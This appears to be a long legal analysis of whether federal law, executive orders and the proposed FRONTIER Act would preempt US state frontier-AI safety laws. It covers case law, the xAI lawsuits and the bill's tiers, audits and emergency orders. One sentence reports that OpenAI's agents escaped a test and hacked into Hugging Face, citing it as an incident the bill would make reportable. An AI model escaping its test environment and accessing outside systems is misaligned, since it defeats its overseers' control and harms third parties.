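Even thorough federal regulation would probably displace fewer state laws than developers hope. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to preempt state laws on building and operating nuclear plants and laws motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state rules on those plants survived. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining because the federal act regulates uranium only after it leaves the ground. A federal statute on testing models for cyber capabilities might similarly displace state rules on those tests but leave state whistleblower protections in place.

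### Whether a developer can obey both

The avocado example of an impossible conflict, in which one government's maximum oil content is below another's minimum, is a hypothetical from *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). In the actual case, federal rules judged whether Florida avocados were mature by their size, weight and picking date, while California turned away any with less than 8% oil. California rejected about 6% of the Florida fruit. The Court found no impossibility, because growers could comply with both sets of rules by leaving the avocados on the tree a little longer.

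The case weakens the argument of a developer whose only complaint is that state rules are stricter. A developer that faces two reporting deadlines, for example, can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. No published federal requirement now forbids anything the three state laws require. The June export-control order against Anthropic restricted who could use two models, but no state required the company to serve foreign users.

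### A federal order against disclosure

Complying with both federal and state law could become impossible if a federal order barred a developer from disclosing something it had to report to a state. In the earlier example, a developer learns on 4 January 2027 of a death caused with its stolen model and must report it to New York and Illinois by 7 January. Suppose that on 5 January a federal agency orders the developer to tell nobody outside the federal government about the theft, so that investigators can trace the thieves.

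A court would first ask whether the order has the force of law. An official's request, or a promise of confidentiality in a voluntary testing agreement, would not be enough. Congress has authorized secrecy orders in some settings. The FBI can bar a telephone company from revealing a national security letter (a demand for certain customer records), and the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. But no statute expressly gives an agency a general power to bar AI developers from disclosing their systems' risks.

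If the agency does have the power, the developer cannot file the state reports without breaking federal law. New York might reply that the developer should ask the agency for permission, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), a case about warning labels on generic drugs. The Court found impossibility because the manufacturers could not lawfully change the labels on their own, even though they could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for help.

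The state might also argue that the developer could have avoided the conflict by staying out of New York. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court refused to treat leaving the market as a way to comply with both laws. Otherwise, complying with both would hardly ever be impossible, because a company can always stop doing business.

The developer would therefore win, but its relief would be limited. Federal law displaces state law only to the extent that the two conflict, so the wording of the order matters.

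| What the order forbids | What the developer may leave out | What it still owes the states |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one test result | That result, which the state laws already let it redact | The rest of the transparency report and, as far as the order allows, an explanation of the redaction |
| Describing how the thieves used the model | Those details | An incident report with the date, the reason the event qualifies and a general description |
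| Revealing the theft at all | The ordinary reports of that incident while the order lasts | Its framework, its other transparency reports and reports of other incidents |

In the first case, a court would not need to find preemption, because the state laws' redaction clauses remove the conflict. The second and third cases concern reports to state officials, which no equivalent redaction clause covers. The separate 24-hour duty might not conflict with even the broadest order, since telling the FBI may satisfy it.

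The laws do not specify what happens when such an order ends. The sensible reading is that the developer must then report promptly, because the order no longer keeps it from reporting. A delay to one report would give a court no reason to strike down the whole reporting system.

### Whether the state laws defeat a federal purpose

Obstacle preemption is more promising for challengers because they do not have to show that complying with both federal and state law is impossible. They must show that a state law frustrates the deliberate purpose of a federal measure that has legal force. The administration's purpose is clearly a "minimally burdensome" national policy, which three sets of state reporting duties arguably obstruct.

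But the measure also has to have legal force. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the airbag case, the Transportation Department had issued a binding regulation under a statute and explained why it wanted manufacturers to use a mix of crash-protection devices. A developer has no comparable regulation to cite, because participation in CAISI's tests and the June framework is voluntary.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows that an agency's opinion may count for little without such a regulation. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The manufacturer argued that Vermont could not hold it liable for an inadequate warning because the FDA had approved the drug's label. The FDA had declared in the introduction to a 2006 regulation that such lawsuits obstructed its work. The Court sided with Levine. It found that the manufacturer could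 have strengthened the warning without prior approval, and that the FDA's declaration deserved no deference, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without letting states or other interested parties comment.

A cleverer argument treats the federal government's restraint as a policy. The June order rules out a mandatory license under its section on frontier models. A developer might argue that the White House considered compelling developers and chose cooperation instead, so states may not compel them either.

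The Court considered a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). A woman fell from a motorboat, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer under state law for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them, but the Court unanimously let the suit proceed because that decision did not bar states from regulating the subject.

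An agency can sometimes decide, with legal force, that nobody should regulate a subject. The Coast Guard could perhaps have done so for boat safety, because it had statutory power over the subject. No comparable statute gives the White House power over frontier-model disclosures, and the June order doesn't forbid states from requiring them.

### Presidential policy and enforcement priorities

The administration clearly dislikes many state AI laws. If that were enough to preempt them, a president could repeal state legislation by announcement.

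Two recent Supreme Court cases weigh against the argument that existing federal law already overrides the state laws. In one, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal statute that stopped New Jersey from legalizing sports betting, and explained that preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private actors. The December 2025 executive order instructs federal officials, but it imposes no duties on AI companies and gives them no right to operate free of state disclosure rules.

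*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) concerned three restaurant workers whom Kansas had convicted for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The workers argued that federal officials should decide whom to prosecute for this kind of fraud, because it involved unauthorized employment. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers". New York's Attorney General can therefore fine a developer for a missing report even if the White House would prefer to resolve the matter informally.

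### Foreign affairs

Presidents have more independent power in foreign affairs than at home, so a developer could argue that state transparency rules interfere in the race with China. The best precedent for that argument is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a law that required disclosure. California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The president had signed agreements with Germany and other countries that favored voluntary settlements through an international commission.

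The Court struck the law down 5–4, objecting that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". The situation with AI is similar because the states compel disclosure where the White House prefers voluntary cooperation.

*Garamendi* rested on agreements with foreign governments to resolve wartime claims, while the June framework is for companies and the U.S. government. The Court also thought California had a rather weak interest in insurance sold in Europe decades earlier, but a state has an obvious interest in preventing a cyberattack on its own hospitals.

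*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) narrowed the argument further. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither the treaties nor the president's powers made that instruction binding domestic law. The Court described the *Garamendi* line of cases as covering a narrow practice of settling civil claims with foreign countries.

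An actual international agreement would strengthen a developer's preemption argument. If the president agreed with Britain to keep the results of joint model tests confidential, a court might excuse a developer from publishing those results. The court would have to go much further to excuse the developer from writing a framework or reporting a death.

### What the December 2025 executive order has produced

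The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says the administration should curb the most "onerous" state laws until a national standard exists, which implies that there is none yet. It therefore assigns tasks to several agencies.

| Step | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department has since supported challenges to laws in Colorado and Minnesota |
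| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Conditions on broadband grants | 11 March 2026 | No state named under the order's test, which depends on the Commerce list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on an AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline not yet running |
| FTC policy statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; apparently not final |

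The broadband condition and the FCC proceeding both depend on the Commerce Department's list. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department had missed its March deadline, and it does not appear to have published the list since.

The order requires Commerce to look for laws that make models alter truthful outputs and for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The frontier laws don't make models alter truthful outputs, but officials could plausibly list them for the disclosures they compel, though being listed would not make them invalid.

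In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General created a Justice Department group whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The task force may argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. The government can choose to challenge a law because it conflicts with the president's policy, but it still needs a legal ground to win.

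JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slow route in which Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. The executive order does not require a referral, and the Justice Department joined the Colorado case without a published list.

The order would make states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for money from a federal broadband program that is for purposes other than building networks. It also directs agencies to consider whether their discretionary grants could require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

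Such a condition would not preempt state law. A state could refuse the money and keep enforcing its law, though a poor state might find that difficult. The president also needs authority from Congress to attach the condition. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized the condition. Bullock recounts that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, after the pause's sponsors had tied it to new broadband money.

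The order asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's steps, this one comes closest to what the state frontier-AI laws cover. But the FCC regulates communications, and to adopt such a standard it would need a statute that covers AI models.

The main obstacle to a federal agency overriding state law is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to tell states how to depreciate telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Supreme Court held that Congress had left this to the states, and that an agency "literally has no power to act" unless Congress grants it.

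The FCC had already opened a broader inquiry in the fall of 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, it asked whether state AI laws might stop companies from providing wired telecommunications, which the FCC can address under section 253 of the Communications Act. Section 253 might cover a state law that blocked a telephone network, but a duty to publish a model's risk assessment seems very different from such a law. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports that 23 attorneys general told the FCC that none of their AI laws was "remotely related" to the entry or operation of such networks. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, likewise argued that Congress had given the FCC no power over state AI rules.

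The FCC has lost a similar dispute before. When it repealed federal net-neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but struck down that ban, because the FCC could not block state rules on a subject it had said it lacked the power to regulate.

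The FTC has power over AI companies because its governing act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July it voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement. The FTC (2026) argued that a company may deceive consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. It cited Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law as its example, and said that federal law implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

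The theory is weaker than it sounds, because a company can avoid deception by telling users what its model is designed to do. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that state rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures. It also gives the FTC's likely answer, that a state law may be an obstacle if it pushes developers into distortions they cannot easily explain to users.

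Even that answer does not apply to the frontier laws. They do not require developers to change any model's responses, and they prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To keep a promise in its framework, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens. But the developer would have chosen that promise itself, and few people would feel deceived by such a refusal.

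Another weakness is that the FTC proposed a policy statement, which only explains how the agency reads the law. The FTC can make binding rules against specific deceptive practices, but the statutory procedure is slow. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, told the FTC that the proposal exceeded its authority and could not preempt state AI laws. Courts might give the statement more weight because the FTC invited public comment, which the FDA had failed to do on preemption before *Wyeth*. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means.

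### The lawsuits so far

As far as public reports show, the Justice Department had taken part in two lawsuits against state AI laws by early December 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI filed both, and neither concerns a frontier-AI law.

The first was in Colorado, where xAI sued on 9 April over a 2024 statute meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help with decisions such as hiring and lending. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation.

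A magistrate judge soon paused the case, before any ruling on the law. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly requested the pause because the legislature might change the statute. xAI was to file again within 28 days of new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). Colorado has since revised the act. The equal-protection theory would not work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because they do not regulate discrimination.

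The second case concerns a Minnesota law against AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government give its views without becoming a party.

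On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. The ruling was also a defeat for the Justice Department (Klasfeld 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*), but it is weak evidence about whether other state AI laws are constitutional.

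In November the department announced another AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated job is to police misuse, unlike the January group, whose job is to challenge state laws.

Despite the threat of litigation, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the executive order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

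### The free-speech challenge in California

A case in which the Justice Department has no reported role could matter much more to the frontier laws. In December 2025 xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. The company says the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague.

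These arguments differ from preemption because they rely directly on the Constitution and would limit Congress too. A federal statute with the same disclosure duties would face much the same free-speech challenge.

In March, a federal judge declined to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law. The judge wrote that X.AI, the company challenging the law, had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). X.AI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

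The outcome depends largely on how demanding a test the appeals court applies. The company wants strict scrutiny, under which a state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. The trial judge used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against the company, expects California to win. The article also warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger nearly any disclosure law.

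*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) gives this worry some basis. The Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on controversial subjects.

A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, since judging whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion. California would reply that test results and security practices are facts about a commercial product. I think California has the better argument for test results. Its argument is weaker where a framework must explain which risks the company considers acceptable, although the company still chooses the content.

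SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, so the property argument would be weaker against it. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, though judges there would read it closely. Even a broad ruling against the state might leave confidential incident reporting in place, because reporting a death privately to a regulator is different from publishing an opinion.

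### The dormant Commerce Clause

The executive order's other main constitutional theory is that states regulate beyond their borders. This theory relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. A challenger can bring this claim now because it doesn't require a federal AI standard. The Justice Department could have made this claim in Colorado, but its complaint did not mention the law's interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block.

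A challenger could win most easily by showing that the laws discriminate against out-of-state developers, but all three apply their main duties to local and out-of-state developers alike. The closest thing to favoritism is New York's exemption for academic research by accredited colleges in the state. An out-of-state university could object if it trained a model above the compute threshold and had enough revenue to count as a large developer. A court could fix that by extending the exemption to out-of-state universities, which would leave the duties of OpenAI and Google unchanged.

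That leaves the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats everyone alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them, so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from Arizona. The grower already used a packing shed 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one. The Court found that burden too heavy for such a slight benefit.

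*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) preserved the balancing test but left it hard for challengers to satisfy. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against California's moral and health interests. Six justices still accepted some form of balancing.

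A developer's best argument is that it cannot train a separate model for each state, so each state's law affects its conduct nationwide. On this view, the burden grows as more states pass laws, while each state counts only the benefit to its own residents.

The argument would be much stronger if the laws made developers change their models, but they mostly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. A company can reuse much of that work. If New York's law cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties. A judge would have to weigh that cost against the chance of preventing a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The benefit is uncertain, but even a judge who doubted it would have trouble calling the cost clearly excessive.

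The position could change if the states began to contradict one another. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A trucker crossing between the states would have had to stop and change them, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule. If New York used its rulemaking power to require a report format that Illinois prohibited, the conflict would resemble the one in *Bibb*. A shorter deadline or an extra question on a form would not be enough.

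## Bills in Congress that would displace or preserve the state laws

Congress could displace the state laws with one sentence of express preemption, and the wording of that sentence would determine how many of them survived. Lawmakers and the White House have proposed several versions since 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Three state rules help show how the proposals differ: SB 53's requirements for frameworks and incident reports, SB 315's outside audit, and a law that forbids companies to offer chatbots that encourage self-harm. If filters are too unreliable, a company can comply with the chatbot law only by retraining the underlying model. The law then affects how the developer builds the model, even though it applies to a product on sale.

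### "Limit", "restrict" or "regulate"

The earliest and broadest proposal was a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

That wording would have blocked SB 53, the Illinois audit and the chatbot law. It did not distinguish between developing a model and deploying it, so a court would not have had to decide whether the chatbot law was about training.

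The sponsors shortened the pause from ten years to five, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Alvarez recounts that in November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill. President Trump promoted the idea on social media, but this attempt also failed.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was a recommendation, not a bill. A statute with a test based on burden would be hard to apply. SB 53 mostly requires some paperwork, an annual audit costs more, and retraining a large model could be very expensive. The chatbot law might therefore be the most vulnerable of the three, even though it has the least to do with frontier risks.

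### "Specifically regulating" development

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a 269-page (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026) discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Much like the state laws, it would have required frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, would have assessed the largest developers.

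In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still have enforced generally applicable laws and laws on "post-deployment activities", such as offering or using an AI product.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing the training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it met the safety thresholds for release. Much of SB 53 concerns those decisions, so the draft would probably have displaced the law's framework duty. California might have kept some of its incident reporting, because a developer can lose control of a model long after releasing it.

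The draft would probably have preempted the Illinois audit requirement along with the framework duties that the auditor checks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override SB 315, but this seems inconsistent with the draft's ban on "continuing" such laws in effect. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws most.

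The chatbot law is harder to classify. On a facial reading, a court would look at the law's named subject, which is companies that offer chatbots, so the law would not be preempted. On a functional reading, the court would look at what the law makes companies do. If they could comply only by retraining a model, the law would regulate development and would be preempted.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to choose the functional reading. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compared it with similar wording. The phrase is much narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected with a subject. But it is arguably broader than "expressly regulates", the wording in the federal spam email law, which displaces a state law only if that law's text names the forbidden subject.

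The most useful precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had barred slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and from selling their meat. The federal meat-inspection law prevents states from adding to its requirements, so California defended part of its law as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the defense had succeeded, a state could have regulated slaughterhouses however it liked by banning the sale of meat from any that did not comply.

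A state could do much the same with AI by banning the sale of any chatbot whose model lacked certain training. Bullock's prediction is therefore reasonable, though not certain. He acknowledges that the meat statute's preemption wording is broader than the draft's. States could also argue that Congress included the word "specifically" to spare laws that affect development only indirectly.

On the functional reading, the draft would have covered much more than frontier safety. Bullock thought it would almost certainly preempt California's training-data law, AB 2013, and a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which apply to operators but may in practice require changes during training.

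The preemption would have lasted three years and would not have repealed any state law, so California could presumably have enforced SB 53 again afterward. Bullock worried most that it would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when more capable models might create new risks. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

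House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and progressives in Trahan's own state also objected to it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

### The FRONTIER Act's federal duties

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with four cosponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers before it.

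| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
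| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

These tiers don't match the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would have to publish a framework under the bill but not under the state laws. The reverse would be true for a company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years.

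The bill would require developers to report some incidents that state laws don't require them to report. It counts theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report, as in New York and Illinois. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July episode in which its agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face.

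The bill provides for two audits. The compliance audit, which closely resembles the Illinois audit, would check whether a large developer followed its own framework. In the other, an independent verification organization would judge whether a very large developer's framework and protections were good enough, a judgment that no state law requires.

The bill defines good enough protection as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. With a 10% chance, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The bill prescribes no formula, though, and honest auditors could disagree widely about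 both the benefits and the risk.

The verification organization would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would then assess whether it was adequate. No section directly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the government's licensing rules must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". A licensed organization would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

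### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop a company from releasing the model, training it or using it internally.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings.

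Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but generally could not challenge a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one.

This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and the government had acted against Anthropic on that ground, it could not have relied on export controls. It would have had to explain its reasons to the company and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned little at first, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders and rescissions but not provisional orders. The government could still use export controls to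 restrict a model for a different reason.

### "New substantive obligations"

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification related to catastrophic risk;
- incident reporting.

The bill does not define "new" or set a cutoff date. California could therefore argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because companies have had them since January 2026. On that reading, the bill would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force and block only later laws.

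Section 9 is better read as applying to existing laws as well as future ones. If Congress wanted only to prevent future laws, it would have little reason to forbid states to enforce laws as well as adopt them. The sponsors also clearly intended the section to cover existing laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at" state frontier-safety statutes and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. The summary is not part of the law, and some judges would give it little weight, but it supports the natural reading of "enforce".

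The word "new" must still mean something, and it most likely means "beyond what the federal act requires". A state duty that merely repeated a federal one might then survive, leaving companies with duplicate requirements. A stricter state duty would be preempted, and the public would lose the extra protection. A court could avoid this result by treating every separate state filing as a new obligation, but Congress could remove the doubt more easily by deleting the word.

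If section 9 applies to existing laws, it would displace SB 53's main duties on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. It would also displace the Illinois audit requirement, which clearly falls within the three areas. New York and Illinois would probably lose their registration systems too, because the clause mentions registration. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would remain, because they fall outside the three areas.

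The chatbot law would survive. Section 9 expressly preserves laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI. The law's provisions for adults would survive because they do not concern catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill separately protects state laws on deployment that impose no substantive obligations on developers in training a model. A law that forced a company to retrain its model might not qualify for that protection, but it would not need it to survive.

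This is a large change from the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had worried about state authority over privacy and child safety, now backs the bill, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

The incident-reporting clause is still loosely worded. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. A state might therefore be unable to make a developer report that its chatbot's suicide safeguards had failed for adult users. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that drafting problems like this could affect laws that protect patients and consumers.

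Section 9 also applies to companies that build any AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. If a model trained with less computing power became dangerous, the bill would not regulate it and states could not require its developer to disclose catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

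### When federal duties would begin

Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the July text on 1 March 2027, the sequence would be as follows.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States could no longer enforce the displaced duties; the federal duty to publish transparency reports would begin |
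| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to open an incident-reporting system and issue rules on frameworks and auditor licenses |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers would have to publish a framework, register and retain a compliance auditor |
| One year after the first license for a verification organization | Very large developers would have to retain one |

For a year, no law would require a large developer to have a framework. Most developers would probably keep theirs, but California could not punish a developer that ignored its own safety thresholds.

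Ordinary incident reporting would also lapse for up to six months. Suppose thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital on 1 April 2027, and a patient died. The developer would no longer have to file ordinary incident reports with California, New York and Illinois, and the federal reporting system might not exist yet. The bill's 24-hour duty to inform law enforcement would already apply, but only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

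The compliance audit would have the shortest gap, because Illinois will not require one until 1 January 2028, two months before the federal duty would start in this example.

Verification organizations could take much longer to put in place. If the Commerce Department licensed the first one in March 2028, very large developers would not have to retain one until March 2029. The department might also miss its deadlines, as it did with the list of state laws that the president wanted by March 2026.

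Rules for testing and auditing AI may be easier to write than to carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which includes similar evaluations and audits, and found that the most important requirements depended on methods that did not yet exist. A licensed auditor would add little safety without a reliable way to measure the risk.

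Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would start immediately, while the audit market would take years to develop. Some of the bill's supporters agree. One endorsement archived by Capitol Releases asked Congress not to preempt state laws until "their federal replacements are ready".

Congress could close this gap fairly easily by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty began. California's incident reports, for example, would stop only when the federal system opened. The gap would also disappear if courts read "new" obligations to mean only future ones, but Congress should not rely on that.

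Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticized section 9 for having no end date. The June draft would have returned power to the states after three years. Under section 9, if a later administration neglected the federal rules, states could not resume enforcing their own without another act of Congress.

### The case for one national standard

The sponsors argued that developers need one clear set of rules. Trahan promised them "a single, clear national standard to build on" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

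This argument is weaker for the existing frontier laws than for state AI laws in general, because the three frontier laws share most of their text. It would be stronger if many more states passed frontier laws, or if New York used its rulemaking power to depart from the shared approach.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

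It also covers all state AI laws. The association counted 131 enacted in 2025, on subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Displacing three laws on frameworks and incident reports would produce only a small part of any such saving.

Londoño (2026) took the same side in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. He argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that did not leave states free to add requirements.

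### "More protective" state laws

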